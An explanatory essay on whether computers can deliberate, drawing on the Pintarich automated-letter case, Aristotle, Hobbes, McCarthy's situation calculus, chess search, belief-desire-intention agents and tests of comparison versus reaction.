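# Whether machines can deliberate, and what deliberation requires

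## What is deliberation, and what is being denied when people say a computer cannot do it?

To deliberate is to consider the features of one's options in order to decide what to do in light of them. A person's options are the actions she takes to be open to her, including those she will not choose. Philosophers since Aristotle have argued about what deliberation involves and which creatures can do it, and computers are a new candidate. Chess programs have compared possible moves since the 1950s. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, now often write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer or act. Many people still hold that a computer cannot consider choices as people do, though they do not all mean the same thing by this.

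### The Pintarich case

The question also came up in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), in which three judges of the Federal Court of Australia had to rule on whether a letter that a computer had put together was a "decision".

Joseph Pintarich had filed several years of tax returns late. By November 2014 he owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest for paying late. The law allows the office to waive such interest, and Pintarich's accountant asked it to waive all of it. Ian Celantano, the officer who received the request, spoke to Pintarich by phone in early December. According to Celantano's note of the call, the office wanted the tax paid in full "whilst we consider" the interest. Pintarich remembered being told that if he paid by February "it will all be over and done with", and he asked for that in writing to show the bank.

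On 8 December 2014, the office sent a letter that Celantano had not read. He had entered some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system had generated the text. In the letter, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that supposedly included the interest. Pintarich relied on the letter to borrow the money and paid on the due date. The office continued to consider his request, refused nearly all of it in May 2015 and asked for another $344,604.90. A year later it waived part of the interest. Pintarich went to court, arguing that in December 2014 the office had already used its power to waive the interest and could not use it again.

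The judge who first heard the case held that a decision required "a process of deliberation, assessment and/or analysis" by Celantano, and that there had been none about the interest. On appeal, all three judges thought Pintarich's reading of the letter was the natural one, but he lost two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest needed both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion, and that Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. They took this formula from an earlier refugee case about when a tribunal member's decision became final, in which nobody doubted that he had made up his mind. They accepted that the result might look unfair, but thought the situation unlikely to come up often. Arguments from contract and estoppel might have served Pintarich better, but he raised them too late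 for the court to hear.

Justice Kerr dissented. He argued that nobody could rely on an agency's letters if the agency could disregard a letter because the officer had something else in mind. He saw no difference between this letter and one that an officer dictates, gets back with an error in it, and signs without reading. He also thought that the demand for a human mental process was becoming outdated. Government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and at least one statute, the Business Names Registration Act 2011, treated a computer program's decision as the agency's own. "The legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static", he wrote. His test was whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision.

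The majority found that Celantano had reached no mental conclusion, not that computers cannot decide. The template system in the case filled in a form, without receiving the waiver request or comparing anything. The court did not have to rule on a system that takes in an application, checks it against the statutory criteria and produces a result. For such a system, the majority's test raises the question of whether any of its internal processes is a "mental process", while Kerr's test makes that question unnecessary.

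The majority's test in *Pintarich* still stands, but it looks less secure than it did. In the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten* (2026), an officer of the online safety regulator had sent the social media platform X what her office called an informal "complaint alert", and X then hid a user's post in Australia. The officer had not meant to issue a formal removal notice, but the court upheld a tribunal's finding that she had made a reviewable decision to give one. It held that a decision-maker's state of mind is relevant but "not determinative". This makes a decision depend less on what the decision-maker intends, but the mind still matters, because the judges also found that the officer "went through a mental process". *Actions speak louder than intent*, a commentary by the law firm Moray & Agnew, concludes that *Pintarich* survives and that lawyers should treat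 it with caution. An earlier law article, *Deliberation and automation*, had used *Pintarich* to argue for a more flexible reading of "decision".

Parliament, meanwhile, has been authorising automated decisions one statute at a time. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) requires "express legislative authority" for any system that makes an administrative decision under legislation. A bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme grants this kind of authority, and according to Weisenberger's *Robodebt encore?* (2026), it passed in August 2026. The Human Technology Institute (2026), a research centre in Sydney, read the draft as allowing the automation of "many types of administrative decision". While the bill was still before parliament, Barlow reported in *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented expansion of automated government decision-making*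 that it covered even decisions that require the decision-maker to form a state of mind. The government described its purpose more modestly, as help with tasks such as processing claims and payments. There was still no general framework in September, when the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) to supply one.

A statute can give a computer's output the legal force of a decision, but that does not settle whether the computer deliberated. Answering that question requires an account of what deliberation is.

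### Three accounts of deliberation

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, book III, chapter 3, Aristotle says that we deliberate about what is up to us and not yet settled. He reaches this by ruling out other things. Nobody deliberates about the solstices, or about whether the diagonal of a square is commensurable with its side, since these cannot be otherwise, or about luck, such as finding a treasure. People do not deliberate about all human affairs either. No Spartan, for example, deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians. We deliberate more about medicine and navigation than about spelling, because in spelling there is no doubt about how to proceed.

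Aristotle describes deliberation as a search backwards from an end to the means. A doctor takes health as her end and deliberates only about how to bring it about. If several means would work, she asks which is easiest and best. She then asks how to bring that about, and so on until she reaches something she can do at once, which becomes the first step of her action. If the search runs into something impossible, such as needing money she cannot get, she gives up. Otherwise, it results in a choice (*prohairesis* in Greek), which Aristotle defines as a deliberate desire for something in our power. Philosophers have long disputed whether he was right to exclude ends from deliberation.

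A program that starts from a goal and works back to a step it can take immediately has almost exactly the form of the search Aristotle described. He would presumably still have refused to call the result a choice. He thought animals and small children act voluntarily but do not choose, and he would have asked where the machine's desire was and whether the action began in the machine or in whoever built it.

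Thomas Hobbes's definition of deliberation is much less demanding. In chapter 6 of *Leviathan* (1651), deliberation is the whole series of alternating feelings a person has about an action, including appetite, aversion, hope of managing it and fear of trying, until the person does it or thinks it impossible. The last appetite or aversion before acting is the will. Hobbes linked the word "deliberation" to *liberty*, since deliberation ends the liberty we had to do the thing or not. Foreseeing good and bad consequences raises the appetites and aversions, so someone who foresees consequences further ahead deliberates better. Other animals have the same alternation of appetites, so Hobbes concluded that "beasts also deliberate".

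Hobbes thinks animals can deliberate, and he has no obvious reason to deny that machines can too. He defines an appetite as a small motion inside a body that begins a movement towards something, and on the first page of *Leviathan* he asks why we should not say that clockwork automata have an artificial life. A machine whose internal state shifts one way and then the other, and which acts on the last of these states, has the structure his account of deliberation requires. The remaining doubt is whether any of those states is an appetite or only a changing number.

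The most familiar account of deliberation today is weighing. An agent considers the features that count for or against each of several options, then chooses according to how they add up. Celantano eventually did this when considering whether to waive Pintarich's interest. In April 2015 he wrote a memorandum that set out the facts and made findings on each of the statutory criteria, including whether the delay was the taxpayer's fault, what he had done to limit it, and whether a waiver would be fair and reasonable. He recommended against waiving the interest that had built up before the request, but recommended waiving what had built up since, because the office had been slow to answer.

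Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, has a strict version of the same picture. The agent gives each possible outcome *o* a number *U*(*o*) for how good it is, and for each action *a* estimates the probability *P*(*o* | *a*) of that outcome. The expected utility of the action is then the sum

EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*)

taken over all the outcomes, and the agent chooses the action with the highest total. Not everything that bears on a choice fits comfortably into a sum. Celantano believed, wrongly, that he could not waive more than $75,000 on his own authority. That belief did not count as one more point against waiving the interest. It took the waiver off his list of options, although in law it was open to him all along. Hobbes had noticed the reverse case, in which people deliberate about something impossible because they think it possible. In both cases what the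 agent deliberates about depends on what the agent takes to be open.

Of the three accounts, weighing seems the easiest for a machine to satisfy, since computers are good at adding up scores. The difficulty is what it means for a feature to "count for" an option, because a feature can raise an option's score without the system treating it as a reason. Philosophers such as Philip Pettit have tried to say what more a reason involves. Many programs weigh options if weighing is only adding up scores, but that isn't enough to show that they deliberate if a deliberator must also see why the features matter.

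### Deliberation and its neighbours

Deliberation is easy to confuse with decision because the two usually occur together, but either can happen without the other. A decision settles a matter, whether or not anyone has deliberated about it. The judges in *Pintarich* discussed a case in which two organisations had applied to the Shire of Broome to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. By granting one application, the shire also decided to refuse the other, even if nobody there had considered the refusal. Celantano, by contrast, deliberated carefully in his memorandum but sent it to a senior officer to decide.

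Choice is taking one option over another. A shopper who reaches for one of two identical tins has made a choice but had nothing to deliberate about. An intention is a settled plan to act, and it limits what is still worth considering. Once Pintarich intended to pay by 30 January, he could stop thinking about whether to pay, but he had to work out where to borrow the money.

Practical reasoning, which ends in an action or an intention, also differs from reasoning about what is true, which ends in a belief. A lender reasons about what is true when calculating how much interest has accrued on a debt, and reasons practically when deciding whether to waive that interest. Aristotle made the same distinction when he wrote that all deliberation is inquiry but that some inquiry, such as mathematics, is not deliberation. Even great skill at proving theorems therefore does not show whether a program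 deliberates.

In the philosophy of mind, intentionality is the property of being about something. The belief that Hobart is in Tasmania is about Hobart, while a pebble is not about anything. Despite the name, intentionality has no special link to doing things intentionally. The ink that marks Hobart on a map is also about Hobart, but only because people read it that way. Philosophers call this derived meaning. Much of the argument over machines is about whether their internal symbols have any meaning that is not derived.

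Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of a system at one time fixes all its later states. An ordinary program comes close to fitting this definition, since it will do the same thing whenever it starts in the same state with the same input. Whether determinism is true of the universe, including people, is an open question.

Compatibilism is the view that free choice is possible even if determinism is true. Compatibilists such as Hobbes typically say that freedom depends on how an action comes about, for example whether it results from the agent's own wants without anything standing in the way. Their opponents reply that an agent who could not have done otherwise, given exactly how things stood, never had a choice to make.

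### Five separate denials

With these distinctions in hand, the remark that computers cannot consider choices as people do turns out to cover at least five different claims.

1. Computers compare nothing. A program passes from input to output, and talk of its "considering" things is a description that people lay over the mechanism.
2. Computers have no real alternatives. The program and its input together fix what it will do, so the options that it rejects were never open to it.
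3. A computer's symbols mean nothing to it. The machine may shuffle tokens that stand for moves or patients or tax debts, but they stand for those things only to the people who use it.
4. Computers do not grasp reasons. A feature of an option can change the output without the machine ever taking that feature to count in favour of the option.
5. Computers have no ends or concerns of their own. Somebody else supplies the goal, and nothing is at stake for the machine in reaching it. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had something like this in mind when he allowed that computers can decide but denied that they can choose.

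People who make the remark often shift between these claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others. Someone can think that a chess program's next move is fixed in advance and still accept that the program compares thousands of positions to choose it. Whether the move is fixed need not matter to someone whose objection is that the program's symbols are empty. We can largely settle whether a program compares anything by looking at how it works, but what it takes to grasp a reason is a philosophical question before it is an empirical one. Saying "as people do" also assumes that people deliberate in a particular way, which they may not. The following sections examine the claims one at a time, beginning with what a program does when it compares its options.

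## What does a program do when it considers options?

A navigation app choosing a route and a chess program choosing a move do roughly the same thing. Each lists possible actions, works out what they would lead to, and picks one by ranking the results. Engineers call such a system deliberative, in contrast to a reactive system, in which the present situation determines the action with no comparison of consequences. An automatic door is reactive because it opens whenever its sensor detects movement.

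*What is an intelligent system?* (2020) sets three conditions for calling a system's choice of action deliberative. The system must represent its goals explicitly, generate possible actions by predicting their effects, and apply a criterion to select the best. The first condition matters in practice because an operator can change a goal that the system stores explicitly. An automatic door's goal of letting people through, by contrast, exists only in how its designer connected the sensor to the motor. None of the conditions requires a system to understand a reason, so calling a system deliberative in the engineers' sense does not settle the philosophers' dispute.

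### McCarthy's two-part mechanism

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", described the comparison of options in a few lines of logic in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002, revised until 2005). He split the mechanism that determines an action into two parts. The first computes the possible actions and their consequences, and the second decides which action is preferable and does it. He thought that anything with this structure has a simple kind of free will, even if its next step is fixed in advance, but many philosophers would dispute that claim.

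McCarthy used the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change things. A situation *s* is the way things stand at some moment. The expression

*Result*(*a*, *s*)

stands for the situation that would follow if the agent did action *a* in situation *s*. *Prefers*(*agent*, *s*₁, *s*₂) means that the agent prefers situation *s*₁ to situation *s*₂. For an agent with two possible actions, *a*₁ and *a*₂, McCarthy defined the choice like this:

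*Choose*(*agent*, *a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = *a*₁ if *Prefers*(*agent*, *Result*(*a*₁, *s*), *Result*(*a*₂, *s*)), and *a*₂ otherwise.

Another formula adds that the agent does whatever *Choose* picks out:

*Occurs*(*Does*(*agent*, *Choose*(*agent*, *a*₁, *a*₂, *s*)), *s*).

His example is "greedy John". In situation *S*₀, John can do *A*₁ and end up with $2 million, or do *A*₂ and end up with $1 million. He prefers any situation in which he is richer. It follows that he does *A*₁.

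*Result* covers both futures, but *Choose* determines which one comes about. The future in which John has only $1 million never happens, but the mechanism has to compute it to reject it. This answers the claim that computers compare nothing, at least for programs built this way.

The formulas assume that John is greedy, and McCarthy said that a substantial theory of *Prefers* was beyond the scope of his paper. The results include only the parts of the world in the agent's model, which in John's case means his wealth. If *A*₁ were robbing a bank, nothing in these formulas would count against it. McCarthy thought that working out what sort of thing *Result*(*a*, *s*) should be was part of the difficulty of building human-level AI.

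He also considered letting agents have preferences between actions instead of between results, but doubted that this was needed. A person who refuses to lie, whatever the consequences, seems to be a counterexample. She fits his scheme if "I have lied" counts as part of the result, though it is less clear that this describes how she thinks.

### Deciding whether to look first

Greedy John knows exactly what each action will lead to. Most programs have to work with probabilities. Suppose a navigation program can send a driver along route A, which always takes 30 minutes, or route B, which takes 20 minutes when the road is clear and 60 when it is jammed. The probability that B is clear is 0.7. The average time for B is then

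0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 14 + 18 = 32 minutes,

so a program that minimises average time chooses A.

Now suppose that the program can spend one minute checking the traffic before the driver sets off. If B is clear, the driver takes B and arrives after 21 minutes, including the check. If B is jammed, the driver takes A and arrives after 31. The average falls to

0.7 × 21 + 0.3 × 31 = 14.7 + 9.3 = 24 minutes.

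| What the program does | B clear (probability 0.7) | B jammed (probability 0.3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 30 min | 30 min | 30 min |
| Choose B | 20 min | 60 min | 32 min |
| Check, then choose | 21 min | 31 min | 24 min |

The check helps because the program's choice depends on what it finds. If the check took no time, the trip would average 23 minutes, so checking is worth it as long as it takes less than seven minutes. If B took 35 minutes even on a clear road, the program would choose A whatever the traffic was like, and checking would only waste time.

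The program can therefore treat "check the traffic" as one more action on its list. That action leads to a situation where the program has more information and chooses again. The program compares this result with the results of setting off at once to decide whether to get more information before acting.

A driver with a train to catch in 35 minutes might care only about the chance of arriving in time, rather than the average time. That chance is 70% for B and 100% for both A and checking first. Changing the criterion doesn't change the predicted journey times, which is one advantage of keeping McCarthy's *Result* and *Prefers* separate.

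People often deal with uncertainty by looking or moving, without calculating any probabilities. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, gives everyday examples in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2008). A thirsty person who cannot tell whether a mug contains water can stand up and look inside instead of estimating the odds. Someone walking towards a doorway who might hit the right side of the frame can aim a little further left, without finding out whether he would have hit it. Sloman thinks robots could avoid a lot of reasoning about probabilities in the same way, by moving to where the answer is clear.

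### Searching through an opponent's replies

After checking the traffic, the navigation program has another choice to make, so its possible futures form a small tree. A chess program's tree also branches at the opponent's moves, and the opponent will try to pick the branch worst for the program.

Suppose a chess program can either castle or take a pawn, and the opponent has two sensible replies to each move. The program scores the four resulting positions from its own side, counting a pawn as 1.

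| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Take the pawn | Move the king to safety | +1 |
| Take the pawn | Trap the queen | −8 |
| Castle | Defend the pawn | 0 |
| Castle | Exchange knights | +1 |

A program that looked only at the immediate effect of its own move would take the pawn, because that gains one point. A program that looks one reply further works backwards from the ends of the tree. For each of its own moves, it takes the lowest score among the opponent's possible replies, which is −8 for taking the pawn and 0 for castling. It then castles, because that move has the higher score. Programmers call this procedure minimax because the program maximises its score on the assumption that the opponent minimises it.

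The program can often skip part of the tree. Suppose it examines castling first and establishes that this move scores at least 0. If it then finds that taking the pawn lets the opponent trap the queen, for a score of −8, it can reject that move without examining the opponent's other replies, since they could only lower the score. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the search's final score.

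Even with pruning, the tree soon grows too large. With 30 legal moves in each position, there are 810,000 ways for each side to make two moves. A full-strength program therefore stops at some depth and estimates how good the positions there are. Older programs did this with hand-written rules about factors such as material and king safety, while the strongest ones now use a trained neural network. A disaster just beyond that depth may not show up in the estimate.

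In a paper on free will, McCarthy (2000) wrote that the usual chess program, in his view, considers its choices in a rather limited way, because it scores each move and compares only the scores. Human players compare the consequences themselves. They may prefer one position because it has an open file for a rook, without scoring the advantage. They also think about the set of choices as a whole. Players call a position "cramped" if it has few moves that avoid disaster, and they try to cramp their opponents even when they see no other benefit. McCarthy suspected that a program would need this richer way of considering choices to play as well as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, with only a millionth of the computing power.

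### Plans that limit what there is to consider

A chess position stays the same while a program thinks about it, apart from the clock, but a robot in an office may work out the best thing to do only to find that the situation has changed. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argued that neither of the main traditions, decision theory and AI planning, had dealt properly with this problem. Decision theorists took the options as given and asked how to weigh them. AI researchers wrote programs that searched for ways to reach a goal, but they usually assumed that nothing would change before the plan was ready.

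Their solution came from Michael Bratman's philosophical work on intention. On his account, an intention commits the agent in a way that a desire does not. Someone who has decided to go to a meeting works out how to get there, ignores options that would make her miss it, and plans the rest of her day assuming she will be there.

Plans can limit later thinking in this way while leaving many details open. A person can decide to buy a book before deciding which shop to go to or which card to use. What she leaves open affects which other plans conflict with her plan. If she plans to spend all her cash at lunch, she cannot also plan to pay for the book in cash, but she can still plan to buy the book.

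Bratman and his co-authors turned this account into a design for an artificial agent. The agent stores its beliefs, desires and intentions, which is why this is called a belief-desire-intention design. The agent also has a library of recipes for achieving particular effects.

1. A means-end reasoner looks at the agent's unfinished plans and proposes ways to complete them. For a plan to read a book, it might propose going to the library or the bookshop.
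2. An opportunity analyser proposes other options when something in the surroundings changes.
3. A compatibility filter removes options that conflict with the existing plans.
4. A deliberation process weighs the options that are left and produces a new intention, which joins the agent's plans and narrows the next round.

The filter is only useful if it uses much less computation than deliberation, and a filter that uses so little will make mistakes. Bratman and colleagues call it "leaky" if it lets through options that conflict with the agent's plans, and "clogged" if it blocks options that don't conflict with them. Celantano's mistake about the limit of his authority worked much like a clogged filter.

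An agent that never reconsidered its plans would also miss emergencies and good opportunities. The design therefore includes a filter override, a set of conditions under which the agent considers an option that conflicts with its plans. The agent then weighs the option against what it already intended to do, and may still keep its original plan.

The paper illustrates this with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie goes to fix a faulty display, bringing a new picture tube to replace the old one. When she arrives, she finds that someone has turned the contrast down. If this triggers the override, Rosie reconsiders and turns the contrast up, which saves an expensive part. In another version, she finds that the old tube is repairable and makes a complicated comparison between repairing and replacing it. Repair turns out to be slightly better, but the time she spent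 comparing was worth more than the difference. In a third version, Rosie finds a spare tube of another kind but uses the one she brought. That can be the right policy even when the spare is slightly better, if comparing them would have kept her from more important work.

No design can avoid all of these mistakes, because if Rosie reconsiders less readily, she wastes less time but misses more improvements. An override that triggered deliberation only when it would lead to a worthwhile change of plan would make deliberation unnecessary, the authors point out, since the agent could just switch to the new option whenever the override triggered.

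According to *Planning Agents*, the first belief-desire-intention design that anyone implemented was the Procedural Reasoning System, in 1987. Researchers later tested the 1988 design in a simulated world called Tileworld, which Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, describes in detail. An agent moves around a grid and earns points by pushing tiles into holes, while new holes keep appearing. In the version by Martha Pollack, one of the paper's three authors, and her colleague Ringuette, the override triggers when

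points for the new hole − points for the current hole > *v*,

where the experimenter sets the threshold *v*. With *v* at 10, an agent heading for a 20-point hole will ignore a new 25-point hole but stop to consider a 40-point one.

When the agent does deliberate, it can use a fuller measure that divides a hole's points by the agent's distance from the hole plus twice the distance from the hole to each tile needed to fill it. Suppose the 20-point hole is 4 steps away and needs one tile, which lies 3 steps from the hole. Its value is 20 / (4 + 6) = 2. If the 40-point hole is 12 steps away and its one tile lies 14 steps from it, its value is 40 / (12 + 28) = 1. After reconsidering, the agent therefore keeps its plan to fill the 20-point hole.

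How often an agent should reconsider depends on how fast its world changes. In experiments with a simpler Tileworld, Kinny and Georgeff found that agents that always finished what they had started did best when the world changed slowly, while agents that reconsidered at every step did best when it changed very fast.

Cariani objects that the points rule is too closely tied to one game. Suppose the agent wants to reach a certain total as soon as possible and needs only five more points. A five-point hole right beside it is then better than a distant 20-point hole, but under the rule the agent would never consider the nearer hole. Comparing how desirable the two options are overall would solve this, but that is what deliberation does, so the filter would no longer save any effort. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option looks good enough on a single feature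 that it can check with almost no effort, which here could be how close the hole is. The agent will still sometimes miss a better option that has no such obvious advantage.

### Programs that reason about their own reasoning

Rosie must decide whether to spend more time thinking. *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection* (Doyle, 1980) had already proposed treating reasoning as a kind of action. A program could then reason about which inferences to make, as well as which other actions to take.

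The navigation program's best policy so far, checking the traffic and then choosing, takes 24 minutes on average. Suppose the program could spend two more minutes searching for a third route, with a 10% chance of finding one that always takes 15 minutes. The search would save nine minutes if it succeeded, or 0.9 minutes on average, which is less than the two minutes it would take. If the chance were 50%, the average saving would be 4.5 minutes and the search would be worthwhile. Searching for another route is now an option in the same sense as checking the traffic, although it happens entirely inside the program.

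This calculation also takes time, so the program could first check whether the calculation was worth doing, and then whether that check was worth doing. At some point, it has to follow a rule without weighing whether to follow it. Researchers who have tried to build agents that deliberate about deliberating have usually ended up with rough rules of this kind. One Tileworld agent that Cariani discusses decides whether to reconsider based on the distance to the current hole, its average distance from the rest of the board and an estimate of how many new holes have appeared. Cariani doubts that it helps to call this reasoning about reasoning, since the agent is only running a simple test on its environment.

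Bratman thought that people also reconsider their plans mostly out of habit, and that such a habit is reasonable if it tends to work out well. If he is right, deliberation depends partly on automatic reactions in both people and machines. This weakens the objection that a program compares options using rules it never compared with anything.

Sloman thinks a planner needs a way to keep its suppositions separate from its beliefs, as well as a good rule for when to stop. When the navigation program works out what would happen on a jammed route B, it must represent the driver as stuck in traffic without concluding that the driver is actually stuck. Sloman suggests that an architecture could hold such information in an "encapsulated" form, which prevents the system from using it in the normal way. The same mechanism would help with thinking about the past, telling stories and representing other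 people's mistakes. For example, a system could represent a neighbour's belief that there are fairies in his garden without sharing that belief.

Sloman also thinks that a human-like system needs to keep track of its own thinking. In a later paper, *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, he grants that every planning program has some information about its own state. It has to register whether it has reached its goal and, if not, which steps could extend its unfinished solution. But it normally discards this information as soon as it has used it. To recognise that it has made no progress, or that a problem is unlike any it has met before, a system needs lasting descriptions of what it has been doing. It also needs a part that can produce and compare these descriptions while the rest carries on.

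Sloman calls this "meta-management", because the system controls its own thinking as well as observing it. His proposed architecture also has a fast alarm mechanism that can interrupt everything else in an emergency, as when an animal freezes at the sight of a predator. Fast alarms sometimes go off for no good reason, so one job of meta-management is to control when they may interrupt. An ordinary chess program does very little of this. It compares thousands of positions, but it does not detect that it keeps misjudging a certain kind of endgame and change how it evaluates them. Whether that matters depends on how much of human thinking one counts as deliberation. People also compare options without examining how they do it, so requiring meta-management every time seems too strict.

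### How language-model agents plan

Engineers still use the older categories. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and tests for AI agents, divides agents into deliberative, reactive and hybrid designs. In this scheme, a deliberative agent has an internal symbolic representation of its environment and can reason. The classical version of the deliberative agent goes back to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1976 hypothesis that manipulating symbols is necessary and sufficient for intelligent action.

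Agents built on language models do not fit this scheme neatly. A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. It produces longer texts by repeatedly picking a likely continuation. No programmer has given it a list of possible actions or a function that computes their results. Developers turn the model into an agent by running it in a loop inside an ordinary program. This outer program supplies the task, descriptions of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model then writes its reasoning, known as its chain of thought, followed by an instruction to use a tool, such as one that searches a set of files. The outer program carries out the instruction, adds the outcome to the record, and runs the model again.

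Suppose an online shop asks such an agent to find out why its checkout page is slow and fix it. The model might write that the likely causes are the database, the images or an outside payment service, and that timing each of them would take a minute and show which one to work on. This has the same structure as checking the traffic before choosing a route, except that the model writes its estimates in words and may not calculate anything. It then writes a plan, which the outer program can save as a list of steps. If the database turns out to be fast and the images slow, the model writes a new plan that drops the database work. If a smaller image format then breaks the page on older phones, the model can go back and try another.

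In this example, the same network proposes the options, predicts their results and ranks them, all by continuing a text. It may write down only one plan, for instance when the task is familiar. Developers can make the comparison more explicit by having the outer program run the model several times to get separate plans. A second model can then score them, or the outer program can test each one and keep the best. This restores something like McCarthy's division of labour, in which one part of the system produces possible actions and another chooses between them.

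A written plan also serves some of the functions of an intention in Bratman's sense. It remains in the record that the model receives at each step, which makes steps that fit the plan more likely. Usually, however, no separate filter blocks options that conflict with the plan. The agent may drift from its plan without explicitly deciding to abandon it, especially if part of the plan is lost when a long record is shortened.

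Developers can limit such problems with fixed rules around the model. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends time limits for planning and replanning, and rules for when an agent should deliberate and when it should fall back on safe defaults. In the hybrid designs it describes, a reactive layer handles fast control, while a deliberative layer sets goals and revises plans. Bratman and his colleagues tried to solve a similar problem in 1988, though the model now does most of the reasoning they divided among separate components.

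That makes these agents harder to inspect than a chess program. A programmer can open a chess program's code and find the list of moves, their scores and the line that selects the move with the highest score. With a language-model agent, she can read what the model wrote, but the written comparison may not have determined what the agent did. If the model wrote only one plan, its network may have compared several before producing the text, or it may have reacted to a familiar kind of request without comparing any.

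## How can one tell whether a system compares options or only reacts?

John McCarthy proposed looking at how the system works inside, because two systems can behave identically when only one of them compares options. His example was noughts and crosses. The usual program lists the free squares, works out what would follow from taking each one, and picks the best. But the game has only 5,478 possible positions, so a programmer could instead store the right move for each in a table and have the program look it up. If both programs follow the same strategy, no opponent could tell them apart by their moves. According to McCarthy, only the program that looks ahead considers its choices.

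Chess programs can also either compare moves or only react. Ken Thompson built programs that played endgames with five or fewer pieces from tables. A computer makes such a table by working backwards from the checkmates and recording the best move in each earlier position. It compares the moves only once, when it builds the table. Similarly, a human player who has memorised an opening may have compared the moves carefully at home, but at the board she just plays them. McCarthy thought that training and practice often replace comparison with an automatic response.

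A program that looks ahead and one that looks up its moves in a table can play tic-tac-toe identically until the rules change. Suppose three in a row now loses. Once the programmer changes the line of code that defines a win, the look-ahead program will immediately play the new game well. The other program can't do so until someone computes a new table. A tester who cannot open a system can therefore still learn something about how it chooses by giving it problems for which it has no stored answer.

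### Testing apes and frogs

McCarthy proposed an experiment to find out whether apes consider the consequences of their actions. An ape moves a lever left or right, which pushes a prize off one side of a shelf or the other. The prize hits a baffle that deflects it to the ape or to a rival. The experimenter sets the baffle before each trial, and the ape can see the whole apparatus.

With a single baffle, the ape might learn which way to push for each setting without ever predicting where the prize will go. McCarthy therefore suggested six baffles in sequence, each with two settings, giving 64 combinations. The ape would practise on 32 of them. If it could then solve the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy thought it would be reasonable to conclude that it can follow the bounces in its mind.

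Getting all 32 new combinations right would rule out memory and luck. An ape that had only memorised the right push for each practised combination would have to guess on the new ones, and would get about 16 right. The chance of guessing all 32 correctly is 1 in 2³², or about one in four billion.

A cleverer rule could still produce the same result. Suppose each baffle either sends the prize across or lets it continue straight. The prize ends up on the side where it started if an even number of baffles send it across, and on the opposite side if an odd number do. An ape that had learned to check for odd and even could pass without imagining any path. That is a lot to expect of an ape but not of a neural network, so passing would be weaker evidence if the subject were a machine.

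The experiment also tests prediction more directly than comparison. An ape might trace the prize's path from the left side, find that it would reach the rival, and push right without tracing the other path. It would have worked out the consequences of only one action, but it would still have rejected that action because of a prediction, which a purely reactive animal does not do. If the ape failed, that would show little, since it might be able to compare simpler options but struggle to follow six bounces.

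McCarthy suggested looking inside a frog's brain to see whether it compares options. He suspected that a frog that sees two flies reacts directly, without considering what catching each one would be like. But suppose an area of its brain responds differently to the taste of different flies. If that area became weakly active in the same way when the frog only saw the flies, first for one and then for the other, and the frog then chose consistently by taste, McCarthy would change his mind. This test is hard to do on a frog but much more practical on an artificial neural network, because researchers can record every number inside the network, change any of them and run it again.

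### Explanation as the test

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that does not require examining the machine's internal workings. He asked how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move, and described three approaches.

- From the physical stance, the player traces the computer's physical state forward using the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but the calculation would be hopelessly long.
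- From the design stance, she follows the instructions of the program and assumes that the machine will work as its designers intended.
- From the intentional stance, she ascribes information and goals to the computer, such as knowing where the pieces are and wanting to win. She then works out the most rational move for something with that information and those goals.

Dennett called anything whose behaviour people can explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it an intentional system. He added that something is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. Calling something an intentional system does not imply that it really has beliefs and desires. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against a computer, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it.

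We cannot tell the two noughts-and-crosses programs apart by taking the intentional stance. An opponent who predicts each program's moves by asking what the best move would be will be right equally often about both. So if considering options is just being predictable from this stance, either both programs do it or neither does. That is a good reason to think that considering options involves something more.

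In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, keeps Dennett's method but tries to make the answer depend less on the observer. For List, a good explanation of a system as an agent is evidence that it is one but does not make it one, much as a driving licence is only evidence that someone can drive. On this view, an AI system has free will if it is an intentional agent with alternative possibilities and control over its actions. List would attribute free will to a system only if viewing it as a choosing agent is "explanatorily clearly superior" to not doing so.

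For this reason, List denies that a chess computer has free will, whereas McCarthy had granted it a simple form. List accepts that one can describe the computer as an agent that considers every legal move and chooses the one that best serves its goals. But one can also describe it, without mentioning choice, as a mechanism with a fixed rule that leads from each position to exactly one next position, and List thinks this explains its behaviour about equally well. The same goes for a thermostat, which one could describe as choosing to turn on the heating because it believes the room is too cold. Explanations of human behaviour, by contrast, often need to mention choice. Political scientists who explain why someone voted for a party assume that she could choose between parties and preferred some to others.

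The choice-free description of the chess computer does not fully replace the description in terms of choice. Under it, the computer follows a rule, but to find out which move the rule gives for a new position, someone has to score the possible moves and take the highest. List concedes in a footnote that if the rule has to refer to the computer's original goals, one might argue that the choice remains. A programmer could write out the whole rule as a table for noughts and crosses, but not for chess, which has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions.

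A programmer could instead explain the chess computer by going through its code, without mentioning beliefs or desires. But the code works by comparing moves, so the explanation would still describe everything McCarthy meant by "choice", even without using the word.

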